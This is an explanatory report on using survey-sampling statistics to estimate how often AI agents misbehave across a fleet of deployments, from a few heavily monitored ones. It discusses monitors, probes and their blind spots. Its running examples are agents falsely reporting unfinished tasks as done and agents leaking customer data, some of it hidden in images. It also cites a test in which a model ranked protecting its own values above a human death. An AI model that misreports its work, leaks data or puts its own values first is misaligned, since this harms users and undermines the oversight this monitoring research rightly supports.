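# Inferring the behavior of a whole fleet of AI deployments from a few heavily instrumented ones

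## Fleets of AI deployments and what is observed in each

When a company trains a large language model (a program that reads and writes text and can operate other software), banks, clinics, software firms and private users all run it at the same time, each with their own instructions and data. Each such installation is a deployment, and a fleet is all the deployments that someone wants to draw a conclusion about. Developers and regulators can study a few deployments closely but have little data on the rest, so any statement about the whole fleet relies on inference from those few. Survey statisticians have long dealt with this kind of inference, as have engineers who estimate the wear on a whole wind farm from a handful of turbines full of sensors.

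### Shared weights, local context

Thousands of AI deployments may run on identical model weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Each deployment has its own system prompt (the standing instructions that the customer writes), tools the model can call (such as a search engine or a payment system), documents it can access, users, and any memory it keeps of earlier sessions.

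Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) and found that nearly all of them are built on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. When a business builds its own agent on a vendor's platform, they describe the result as a joint product that neither side fully sees, because the vendor cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

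A few well-studied deployments reveal more about the rest of a fleet when behavior depends mainly on the model's weights, which the deployments share, than when it depends mainly on local context. Measurements so far suggest that both matter, but their relative influence varies greatly with what researchers measured. For coding agents, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that the model is the main driver of both behavior and success, and that the software framework around it matters less with each generation of models. By contrast, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that across 1,140 runs by six models, the quality of the task description contributed more to consistency than the choice of model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes 33% of the variation in agents' test results across 54 models to the individual task, 26% to the benchmark and 24% to unexplained variation,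 which leaves less than a fifth for everything else, including the model. These shares depend on how varied the tasks are, and the model's share would be larger if the tasks were nearly identical. The influence of system prompts also varies by task. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) finds that the prompt explains on average 24% of the variance in outputs within a benchmark, but 43% on school mathematics problems and under 2% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

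The cleanest comparison holds the weights fixed and changes only the context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as "better vibes" or life expectancy, either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On the one model for which they ran all the controls, changing the purpose shifted the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the setting that controls randomness. In a second experiment, the models ranked 50 outcomes, from winning a dollar to nuclear war. The overall order was similar across contexts (an average rank correlation of 0.96), but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one comparison. With the school-essay framing, Claude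 Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none with the news, Reddit or neutral framings.

These are choices stated in a test, which is different from misconduct by a working agent. The manipulation was also mild, changing two lines of text but not the tools or data. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues, from admittedly preliminary evidence, that the software which feeds an agent its inputs and executes its actions can make the agent behave differently from the bare model. Still, the pattern is a useful first guide. A model's broad tendencies probably carry over from one deployment to the next, but its finer judgments, including some that matter for safety, may not.

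### Deep and light observation

In an instrumented deployment, the operator keeps full transcripts, every tool call with its result, and the model's written reasoning before it answers. Experts then read some of these records. They can reveal problems that the final answer hides. For example, an agent may report that it has issued a refund when only the tool log shows that the payment failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists faulty reasoning, unused tools and endless loops among the failures that appear in the full record of a run but often not in its output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

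A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. A probe is a small classifier that reads them and returns a score for one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used at Google DeepMind, which is to run texts labeled harmful or harmless through the model, save the activations from one of its middle layers, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The model produces its activations anyway, so the only added computation is the probe itself. It is harder to know whether a probe still works on deployments unlike those it learned from. Reading activations also requires access to the machines that run the model, which a bank renting a model over the internet does not have.

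Light observation provides much less information: session counts, error codes and perhaps an automatic score. It is also common. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public information on 30 agents and found that 10 provide detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when a user reaches a usage limit. Regulators generally see less than developers do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market.

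In a hypothetical fleet, a developer serves one model to 10,000 deployments, each of which handles 1,000 sessions a month. The developer has heavily instrumented 200 of them, or 2%, and observes the other 9,800 lightly. It also has an automatic score for all 10,000 that rates how much misbehavior each deployment's sessions seem to contain. The score misses some misbehavior and flags some innocent sessions. The developer can check it against expert findings only for the 200 instrumented deployments.

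### Why depth is rationed

Ten million sessions a month are too many for people to read. At five minutes a transcript and 150 working hours a month, reading them all would take more than 5,500 reviewers. Even the 200 instrumented deployments would need about 110, so in practice experts read a sample there too. The work is also hard to delegate. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank's agent that signs up new clients. When software flags a possible violation, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

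Machines can do some of the reading, but the cost depends heavily on the design. A monitor that is itself a language model costs money for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) works out that the cost is proportional to the length of the session if the monitor reads each message once, but grows with the square of the length if it re-reads the whole session so far at every step. For 100 equally long messages, re-reading means 5,050 message-readings instead of 100. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of running the service. They propose letting a probe decide the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model, which gave fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth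 of its cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a similar two-stage design to cut the overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

Cost is now a weaker reason not to screen automatically, but keeping the records takes a lot of storage. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that capturing one layer of activations from a mid-sized model added almost no time (0.067% when the model handled eight requests at once) but produced 4 to 41 mebibytes of data, depending on the length of the text. With one 41-mebibyte capture per session, the hypothetical fleet would generate about 400 terabytes a month.

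Privacy and contracts would limit observation even if storage and labor were free. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US standards agency NIST, lists obstacles to monitoring drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. Activity logs may hold personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also block sharing. A developer may not know what a customer uses its model for unless the customer monitors that use and reports it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes two zero-retention arrangements. Under the older one, the company can observe a customer's deployment only lightly because it stores no prompts or responses after returning an answer, though it may keep usage statistics from its coding tool.

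Anthropic tried to narrow this gap in June 2026, when it made 30-day data retention a condition of using its strongest models. It argued that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Banks, health-care providers and law firms could not accept the condition, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). By September the company had announced an alternative in which the monitoring data would be kept in cloud storage under the customer's control, and the customer would decide who reviews flagged activity. OpenAI had announced a comparable system the month before. Under such arrangements the records exist, but a researcher at the developer could not simply open them to compare transcripts from many customers.

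Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, alter them and run them on private machines without having to negotiate a contract or send the developer any data. The invented fleet excludes these open-weight copies, which makes it easier to study than many real fleets, because the copies would not have even a basic score.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest. At present, they write, companies decide this by engineering budget. An agent that summarizes meeting notes needs far less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. This makes sense for preventing harm, since an hour of a reviewer's time prevents more harm at the loan desk. It is a worse way to learn about the fleet, because 200 loan desks and hospital wards don't represent 10,000 mixed deployments. They also cite a practice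 from network security, where operators log perhaps one data packet in 1,000. A thin sample of all traffic does show what ordinary traffic looks like. Dividing a limited sample between preventing harm and learning about the fleet is a standard problem in sampling theory. In practice, the banks and hospitals with the strongest case for instrumentation often also have the strongest reasons to refuse it.

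### Five questions about "behavior"

Suppose the developer of the invented fleet worries about one fault, that the agent reports a task as finished when it is not. "How does the fleet behave?" could then mean any of the following:

1. In what share of all sessions does the fault occur?
2. In what share of deployments does it occur, either at all or more often than some limit?
3. Does it occur in one named deployment, say at a particular hospital?
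4. Does it occur anywhere?
5. How much harm does it do in total?

Prevalence can mean the share of sessions affected or the share of deployments affected, and the two can differ widely. In a fleet of ten deployments with 100 sessions each, ten faulty sessions are 1% of the total. If all ten occur in one deployment, the fault affects 10% of deployments, but if each deployment has one, it affects 100%. The remedy would probably differ too. A fault in a single deployment suggests a local cause, such as a badly written instruction or a broken tool, whereas a fault that occurs everywhere at the same low rate looks more like a property of the weights. When traffic is unequal, the share of sessions can be the larger of the two. If one deployment handles 9,100 sessions, all of them faulty, and nine others handle 100 each without a fault, then 91% of sessions are affected but only 10% of deployments.

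Neither share is enough to determine whether the hospital's deployment has the fault. A fleet-wide figure provides a starting estimate, which the hospital's own easily obtained score or its records can then improve. One confirmed case proves that the fault occurs somewhere in the fleet, but finding none in 200 deployments doesn't rule it out in the other 9,800.

Total harm depends on severity as well as frequency. A single false report that a patient received a drug may do more harm than thousands of false reports about meeting notes. Some harm also can't be detected by reading individual transcripts. Rao and colleagues relay the concern that incident reports will miss damage spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case reveals it. For example, an agent might screen loan applications slightly more harshly for one group. An expert might find every transcript defensible, and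 the pattern would appear only when someone compared many decisions together.

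## What a randomly chosen subset can establish

The developer of the invented fleet wants to know the share of sessions in which its agents report a task as finished when it is not. Suppose it numbers its 10,000 deployments, has a computer pick 200 at random, and instruments those. Experts read transcripts from all 200 and find the fault in 1.9% of sessions. The developer can then calculate how far the fleet's true figure is likely to be from 1.9%, without assuming anything about how the deployments resemble one another. It learns much less about any one of the 9,800 deployments it didn't instrument.

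Every deployment in this fleet handles the same number of sessions, so the average of the deployments' fault rates equals the share of all sessions with the fault. If traffic were unequal, the developer would have to estimate how many sessions across the fleet have the fault and divide by the total number of sessions.

### Chance enters only through the draw

Statisticians call this approach design-based inference. It treats each deployment's fault rate this month as fixed, even if unknown, so chance only affects which 200 deployments the computer picks. A different draw would have given a slightly different average. Because the developer knows how the draw works, it can estimate how widely such averages scatter around the fleet's true average.

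Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) laid the foundations for drawing conclusions from a random sample. Many statisticians then thought it just as good to choose a sample deliberately so that it matched the population's known averages. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had done this with their country's 1921 census, keeping the records of 29 of the 214 districts. Their sample matched the national averages well on the seven characteristics they used as controls, but its averages for other characteristics were often wrong, and its distributions were worse still, even for the controls. A developer who hand-picks 200 deployments to match the fleet's mix of industries and traffic could likewise get a wrong estimate of the fleet's fault rate.

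Neyman objected that the accuracy of a deliberately chosen sample rests on assumptions "which it is impossible to test except by an extensive enquiry". A random sample supports what he named a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a chosen share of samples, say 95%, whatever the population looks like. The 95% applies to the method over many samples, so any single interval may miss the true value.

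The width of the interval depends on the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a sample's average and the fleet's true average. For n deployments drawn from a fleet of N, the standard error is the square root of (1 − n/N) × S²/n, where S is the standard deviation of the fault rate across deployments. If S is 4 percentage points, a sample of 200 deployments gives a standard error of 0.28 points and a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 2.4%.

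Fleet size has little effect on the standard error. With the same 200 deployments and the same spread, it would be 0.25 points in a fleet of 1,000 and 0.28 in a fleet of a million. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, dates the recognition that precision depends largely on sample size, not the fraction sampled, to the years after Neyman's paper. So the developer has no reason to worry that it has instrumented only 2% of the fleet. To halve the error, though, it would need nearly four times as many instrumented deployments. The interval also becomes less trustworthy when a few extreme deployments account for most of the faults, which is part of the separate problem of rare behavior.

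The chances of selection don't have to be equal. The developer might want to place half of its 200 instrumented deployments among the 1,000 that serve hospitals and banks, where mistakes do the most harm, and half among the other 9,000. A hospital or bank deployment then has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and any other deployment has a 1 in 90 chance. If the fault rate is 6% among hospitals and banks and 1.7% elsewhere, the plain average over the 200 is about 3.9%, far too high for the fleet. Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952) gives the general remedy, which is to divide each observation by its chance of selection. Each sampled hospital or bank deployment then counts as 10 deployments, and each of the others counts as 90. The weighted average is 2.1%, which is correct. The developer must know every deployment's chance of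 selection, and none may be zero. Weighting can't correct for customers who could never have been selected, for example because their contracts forbid instrumentation.

### More transcripts or more deployments

The 200 deployments produce 200,000 transcripts a month, but these are less informative than their number suggests. Sessions in one deployment share a system prompt, tools and users, so they tend to fail in the same ways. An expert who has read 500 transcripts from one clinic learns little about the fleet by reading 500 more from the same clinic.

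The within-deployment correlation, written ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 if two sessions from the same deployment are no more alike than two from anywhere in the fleet, and 1 if all the sessions in a deployment have the same outcome. Clustering increases the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with drawing the same number of sessions individually from the whole fleet. The factor of increase, called the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m sessions from each deployment. With 1,000 sessions per deployment and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 51, so the 200,000 transcripts give the same precision as about 3,900 independent ones.

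| Deployments | Transcripts read in each | Total read | Design effect | Worth in independent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.45 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 5.95 | 3,400 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 50.95 | 3,900 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 1.45 | 13,800 |

Reading 100 transcripts per deployment instead of all 1,000 cuts the number of reviewers needed from about 110 to 11. The other hundred or so reviewers would add about 17% to the information about the fleet's average. However many transcripts reviewers read, 200 deployments with this correlation can never provide more information than 200/0.05, or 4,000, independent sessions. Spreading 20,000 readings over 2,000 deployments instead of 200 would provide four times as much information.

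Neyman made the same complaint about the Italian sample. Some of its districts had close to a million people each, but it was still a sample of 29 districts. He compared the method to staking £100 on one bet, when a hundred £1 bets would have a fairly predictable outcome. For a survey of Polish workers he recommended small units, and the institute in charge drew 1,621 of the 123,383 census districts, with about 250 people in each.

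The right balance between deployments and transcripts also depends on cost. Adding a deployment, unlike adding a transcript, may require a contract negotiation and new storage. If a new deployment costs c₁ and a transcript costs c₂, the most economical number of transcripts per deployment is the square root of (c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ. For example, if instrumenting one more deployment costs as much as reading 500 transcripts, and ρ is 0.05, the most economical number is just under 100.

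The value of 0.05 is invented, and the true correlation probably varies greatly from fault to fault. If a fault comes from the shared weights and occurs at about the same rate everywhere, ρ could be as low as 0.001, and 200,000 transcripts would be worth about 100,000 independent ones. A fault caused by one customer's broken tool might have a ρ of 0.5, and the same transcripts would be worth only 400. The developer can estimate ρ from a first batch of readings before deciding how many more to collect. The formula leaves out the value of deep logs for finding and explaining faults.

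### Correcting the cheap score

Suppose experts read 100 randomly chosen transcripts in each of the 200 deployments. The developer can combine their findings with the score it already has for all 10,000 deployments. The score averages 3.0% across the fleet. Among the 200, it averages 2.8%, but the experts found a true rate of 1.9%, so the score overstates the rate there by 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting 0.9 from the fleet's 3.0% gives an estimate of 2.1%. This is slightly above the experts' 1.9% because it corrects for the 200 having, by chance, lower scores than the fleet as a whole.

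Two-phase sampling collects a cheap measurement on many units and an expensive one on a random subset of them. Neyman developed a theory of it in 1938, after the economist Milton Friedman and a colleague described a study of family budgets in which incomes were cheap to record and detailed spending was expensive. The calculation that gave 2.1% is the difference estimator: the average score over the whole fleet, plus the average of (reviewed rate − score) over the sample. The score can be badly wrong without biasing the result, because the fleet's average score equals the true rate plus the score's average error, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of that error.

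A good score makes the estimate more precise. The formula for the standard error stays the same, except that the spread of the residuals (the gaps between reviewed rate and score) replaces the spread of the rates themselves. If the rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and the residuals one of 2, the standard error falls from 0.28 to 0.14 points, and the 95% interval narrows to between 1.8% and 2.4%. Without the score, the developer would have to instrument about 750 deployments to do as well. (A spread of 4 points around a rate of 2% implies a within-deployment correlation of about 0.07, slightly more clustering than in the table.)

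Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name from 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that its formula is identical to that of the difference estimator, which dates from 1976. A refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the score by a tuning factor, has the same form as the survey statisticians' generalized regression estimator. Mozer credits the newer work with additions that include convenient software and methods for quantities other than averages, such as medians and regression coefficients. Anyone who uses the method on a fleet can draw on fifty years of results about how to choose the sample and what can go wrong.

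The tuning factor matters when the score is poor. Mozer writes that with poor predictions the difference estimator is no more precise than the plain average of the reviewed cases. It can even be less precise. If the score were pure noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the residuals would have a standard deviation of 5 and the standard error would rise from 0.28 to 0.35. The best factor is the covariance of the reviewed rate and the score, divided by the variance of the score. For a score that is pure noise, this factor is zero, so the estimate is just the experts' average.

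A correction that is right for the fleet as a whole can be wrong for parts of it. Suppose the score is accurate on average for the 1,000 hospitals and banks but overstates the fault by 1 point in the other 9,000 deployments. The average overstatement is 0.9 points, as before. If the developer subtracts 0.9 points from both groups' estimates, it reports 5.1% for hospitals and banks instead of the true 6%, and 1.8% for the rest instead of 1.7%. The reported gap between the groups is then 3.3 points instead of 4.3. Mozer derives this error for experiments that compare a treated group with a control group, and shows that labeling more cases doesn't reduce it. Calculating a separate correction for each group solves the problem. Mozer also warns that companies often update language models without notice. If the developer scores the 200 with one version of a model and the other 9,800 with a later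 one, the correction no longer applies to the 9,800.

If the developer uses the same expert reviews to train the score and then to correct it, the score will fit those 200 deployments better than it fits the rest, so the residuals will be too small and the interval too narrow. Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, reviews ways to avoid this. In cross-fitting, for example, the analyst divides the sample into parts and uses each part to check a model trained on the others. Riaño's own proposal keeps a single split between training and checking, but adds the uncertainty from the choice of split to the reported variance. In simulations this recovered much of the accuracy that the intervals had lost, but not all of it, because the estimate itself also had some bias. A developer with only 200 reviewed deployments might do better to train its score on separate data.

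### Where to spend the reviews

Dividing the fleet into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately guarantees that no group is left out by chance. Neyman showed that the number drawn from each group should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. This is usually better than sampling every group at the same rate, which here would mean drawing 20 hospitals and banks and 180 others. The rule is named after Neyman, but the Russian statistician Tchuprow had found it in 1923, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*.

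In the invented fleet, suppose fault rates have a standard deviation of 10 points among hospitals and banks and 2 points elsewhere. Neyman allocation divides the 200 places in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, which is 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 for hospitals and banks and 9,000 × 2 = 18,000 for the rest. Hospitals and banks therefore get 71 places and the rest get 129. Without using the score, the standard error is 0.19 points, compared with 0.26 for the proportional plan. The rule samples hospitals and banks more heavily because their fault rates vary more, regardless of how dangerous the faults are, so it only partly agrees with the practice of watching the most dangerous deployments most closely. It never assigns all the places to one group if rates within the others vary.

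Once the developer corrects a score, the relevant spread is that of the residuals, so reviewers should focus on the groups where the score's errors vary most, as Mozer explains. Even a group with a high fault rate needs few reviews if the score tracks that rate closely.

The developer has to guess these spreads before it has the data, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise than proportional sampling would. If the true standard deviations were 2 points for hospitals and banks and 4 for the rest, the 71/129 split would give a standard error of 0.32 points, against 0.27 for proportional sampling. Neyman warned of this and recommended proportional sampling when nobody knows in advance what the sample will be used to study. His advice applies to AI fleets too, since a sample that is ideal for measuring false completion reports may be poorly suited to measuring leaks of private data.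 The Polish survey estimated its spreads from a preliminary sample of 235 districts.

Several methods published in 2026 turn this pilot into a continuous process. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, select cases in waves and use the results of each wave to choose the next. Earlier approaches often discarded the pilot data or required a single, final decision about each case, whereas here a later wave can select a case that an earlier one passed over. The developer could instrument 50 deployments, see where the score fails, and sample more heavily from those areas in the next 50. The resulting intervals are valid in large samples, provided that each unit's chance of selection stays above a fixed minimum in every wave. A developer would break this condition if it decided after two waves that its meeting-notes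 agents were harmless and stopped sampling them.

A second group of methods directs reviews to individual cases where the automatic prediction is uncertain. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, found that earlier versions can be brittle when the measure of uncertainty is noisy. Their method learns from data how strongly to favor uncertain cases. They tested it on chest X-rays by comparing how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. Matching its accuracy with randomly chosen labels and no predictions would take nearly three times as many labels. Only part of that gain comes from the choice of cases, since the predictions also contribute.

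Many of these methods select each unit with a separate weighted coin toss, so the sample size varies by chance. A developer aiming for 200 deployments could easily end up with 175 or 225. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, replace the tosses with a draw that keeps the unequal chances but always selects the intended number. They prove that in large samples this is never less precise than separate tosses and is sometimes much more precise. They also note that when the predictions guiding the selection are very bad, a plain equal-chance draw can do better than either method.

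The evidence for these gains comes from proofs, simulations and collections of labeled data such as the X-rays, where a researcher can pick any item. Instrumenting a deployment is slower and needs the customer's agreement. The methods would probably transfer more easily to the smaller decision of which transcripts experts should read in deployments that already have full logs.

### From the fleet to a named hospital

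The developer cannot learn from any of this whether the agent at a particular hospital has the fault. A fleet could have an average fault rate of 2.1% with a spread of 4 points if 9,500 deployments had a rate of 1.2% and 500 had a rate of about 19.5%. A larger sample would give a more precise average, but an unsampled hospital would be just as likely to be among the 500.

The ordinary formulas still work for sizable groups. *Sample survey theory and methods* traces the general theory of estimates for such subpopulations, or domains, to the late 1950s. A simple random draw of 200 would include about 20 hospitals and banks. If the standard deviation among them were 10 points, their average would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is enough to show that a group with a rate of 6% has a problem but not how bad it is. The sample will usually contain no data on any particular hospital.

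Small-area estimation fills the gap by borrowing information from similar units. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard model in 1979 to estimate incomes in small American towns, where a survey had reached only a few households. The model combines a direct measurement of the unit with a prediction from data available for every unit. In the fleet, the direct measurement is the experts' finding at the hospital and the prediction comes from the corrected cheap score. The estimate is

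γ × (direct measurement) + (1 − γ) × (prediction), with γ = A/(A + D).

Here D is the variance of the direct measurement, which is large when experts have read few transcripts, and A is the variance of true rates around their predictions. The less reliable the direct measurement, the further the estimate moves toward the prediction. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

Suppose experts read 100 transcripts at the hospital and find the fault in five. The direct measurement is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 points, so D is 4. The corrected score predicts 2%. The developer can estimate A from the other reviewed deployments, where the residuals had a standard deviation of 2 points, so a variance of 4. About half of that variance is noise from reading only 100 transcripts, which leaves an A of about 2. This makes γ one third and the estimate for the hospital 3%. If the model is right,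 the estimate's typical error is about 1.2 points, compared with 2 for the direct measurement and 1.4 for the prediction.

For the 9,800 deployments that no expert has reviewed, γ is zero, so the estimate is the prediction alone. That prediction is typically off by 1.4 points, ten times the standard error of the fleet average. The developer could reasonably use such predictions to decide which deployments to inspect next, but they are weak grounds for declaring any one deployment safe.

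The method's accuracy depends on the model. Shrinkage lowers the average error over many deployments by accepting some bias in each, and the bias is largest for unusual ones. If experts found 20 faults in 100 transcripts at a hospital where the score predicted 2%, the same weights would reduce the estimate from 20% to 8%. But a true rate close to 2% would almost never produce 20 faults, so it is sensible to conclude that the model doesn't fit this hospital. In a fleet with 500 badly broken deployments, a model that assumes moderate scatter around the prediction would underestimate the fault rates of the deployments the developer most needs to find. A more elaborate model could allow for two kinds of deployment, but it would still rely on an assumption about the 9,800 that the developer can check only on the 200.

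### The draw or the model

Survey statisticians have argued for decades over whether such models should be a last resort or the basis of the whole subject. Royall observes in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory* that estimating a population's average amounts to predicting the values nobody has measured. The developer knows the rates in 200 deployments and needs them for 9,800 more. On this view, the developer predicts the missing rates with a model of how rates relate to things like the score, and the selection probabilities are secondary. Model-based calculations treat the sample as fixed and take all the randomness from the model (Valliant, 2025).

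The model-based view has an advantage once the draw is over. Suppose the computer picked only 12 hospitals and banks, when 20 would be typical. The design-based standard error describes the method's average performance over all possible draws, including thousands with plenty of hospitals, but the developer knows that its own draw isn't one of those. A model-based statistician would calculate the likely error for the sample actually drawn. Design-based statisticians can stratify before the draw or reweight the groups to their known sizes afterward, but in doing so they concede that the particular sample matters.

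The opposing worry is that the model may be wrong. In 1970 Royall recommended a return to choosing samples on purpose, to suit a model. Brewer's *The Third Controversy* recalls the shock and describes the paper as "Neyman (1934) being stood on its head". If true rates are a fixed multiple of the score, with a variance that is also proportional to the score, instrumenting the 200 deployments with the highest scores gives the most precise estimate for the fleet. But if the relation is curved, those 200 misrepresent the low-scoring majority, and nothing in the sample would reveal it. Neyman had illustrated this danger with a made-up population of nine districts. As he bent the relation further from a straight line, the estimate that assumed a straight line tended to get worse, while the accuracy of the stratified estimate did not change. Brewer reports that by 1973 Royall had withdrawn the most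 extreme of his recommendations.

Most survey practice has settled between the two positions. A typical example is the difference estimator, which uses a model to gain precision and the random draw to remove the model's bias. Kott describes this "model-assisted" approach as dominant and proposes reversing its priorities. Inference would rest on the model and the sample actually drawn, and random selection would only protect against the model failing. Kott says the two approaches often lead to much the same choices in practice.

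For an AI fleet, the difference matters most when readers have reason to distrust whoever produced the result. A regulator can accept the figure of 2.1% without trusting the developer's score, because it has to verify only how the sample was drawn and the experts' readings. To accept a figure for a hospital that no expert has reviewed, the regulator would also have to trust the developer's model.

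## Rare behavior and what a clean sample proves

False completion reports occurred in about 2% of sessions, which is often enough to measure with a sample. Suppose the developer also worries about a much rarer fault, in which an agent sends a customer's private data to an outside address. A deployment is bad if its agent does this. Experts examine the 200 randomly chosen deployments and find no bad ones. The estimated share of bad deployments is zero, and so is the standard error, because 200 identical results have no spread. But if the fleet had 30 bad deployments, a sample of this size would still contain none of them more than half the time.

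### The rule of three

If a share p of deployments is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 200 clean deployments it is 1.5%, or about 150 of the fleet's 10,000. (An exact calculation that allows for the fleet's finite size gives 147.)

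Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without deaths or complications. They apply it to series of more than 30 patients. Fifty operations without a complication rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

The share of the fleet in the sample hardly affected the precision of an average, but it matters a great deal when very few deployments are bad:

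| Bad deployments among 10,000 | Chance that a random 200 include at least one | Random deployments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 4% | 7,760 |
| 10 | 18% | 2,590 |
| 50 | 64% | 580 |
| 100 | 87% | 290 |

To be 95% sure of including a single bad deployment, the developer would have to instrument 95% of the fleet.

The limit of 150 is the most that the clean sample leaves plausible, and the true number may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. Treating the limit as an estimate in this way can make some of them look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding limits together also exaggerates the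 total. If the fleet served four industries with 2,500 deployments each, and 50 from each were clean, the limit for each industry would be 6%, or 150 deployments. The four limits add up to 600, but the true total could be that high only through bad luck in all four samples at once. Taken together, the same 200 clean deployments put the limit for the whole fleet at 150.

A Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible rates instead of a single limit. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the developer believed before the sample, and updates it with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that with a count of zero the prior should contain real information, because priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 200 clean deployments, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 1.5%, while another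 standard choice (the Jeffreys prior) gives just under 1%. If the developer had found two bad deployments among 1,000 running the previous version of the model, and counted those deployments equally with the new ones, it would expect about 17 bad deployments in the fleet. This estimate is reliable only if the new version behaves like the old one.

### What the reviewers miss

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. For a fleet, thoroughness is the probability s that reviewers recognize a bad deployment, and the limit becomes 3/(s × n). If s is one half, 200 clean deployments are consistent with a rate of up to 3%, or about 300 bad deployments.

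The value of s depends on how often a bad deployment misbehaves. Suppose experts read 100 of each deployment's 1,000 monthly sessions. They have a 65% chance of catching an agent that leaks data in ten sessions a month. If it leaks in only one, the chance falls to 10%, and the limit for deployments of that kind rises to 15% of the fleet, or 1,500 deployments.

The same 20,000 clean transcripts also put an upper bound on the share of sessions with a leak, but the bound depends on whether leaks cluster within deployments. If leaks occur independently across sessions, the bound is 3/20,000, or 1,500 of the fleet's ten million monthly sessions. If a bad deployment leaks in every session, the sample has only 200 independent observations, one per deployment, and the bound is 3/200, or 150,000 sessions. A sample without leaks can't show which case applies.

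Dividing by s also assumes that reviewers miss cases at random. If they catch every leak in plain text but never notice data hidden in an image, and the two kinds are equally common, they catch half of all cases. A clean sample then puts an upper limit of about 150 on the number of deployments leaking in plain text, but no limit on the number leaking through images.

Veterinary authorities face this problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the statistical methods for supporting such a claim, note that absolute proof would take a perfect test of every animal. Authorities instead choose a "design prevalence", the lowest rate they want to be able to detect, and calculate the chance that their program would detect the disease if it were present at that rate. They also define in advance what counts as a case, the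 population and the period covered. If the developer chose a design prevalence of 1%, or 100 bad deployments, its sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of detecting the problem with perfect review and 63% with review that catches half of cases. Statistics can't determine whether 100 leaking deployments is an acceptable threshold, because that is a judgment about harm.

Reviewers may also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 1% of good deployments, a clean fleet would still produce about two findings in a sample of 200. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that sets a cutoff above zero, so that a few positive results don't overturn the conclusion. With only 200 deployments, it seems simpler to investigate every finding. Meletis and colleagues give this kind of follow-up as the usual reason for ignoring false alarms in disease surveillance.

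### Sampling where the risk is

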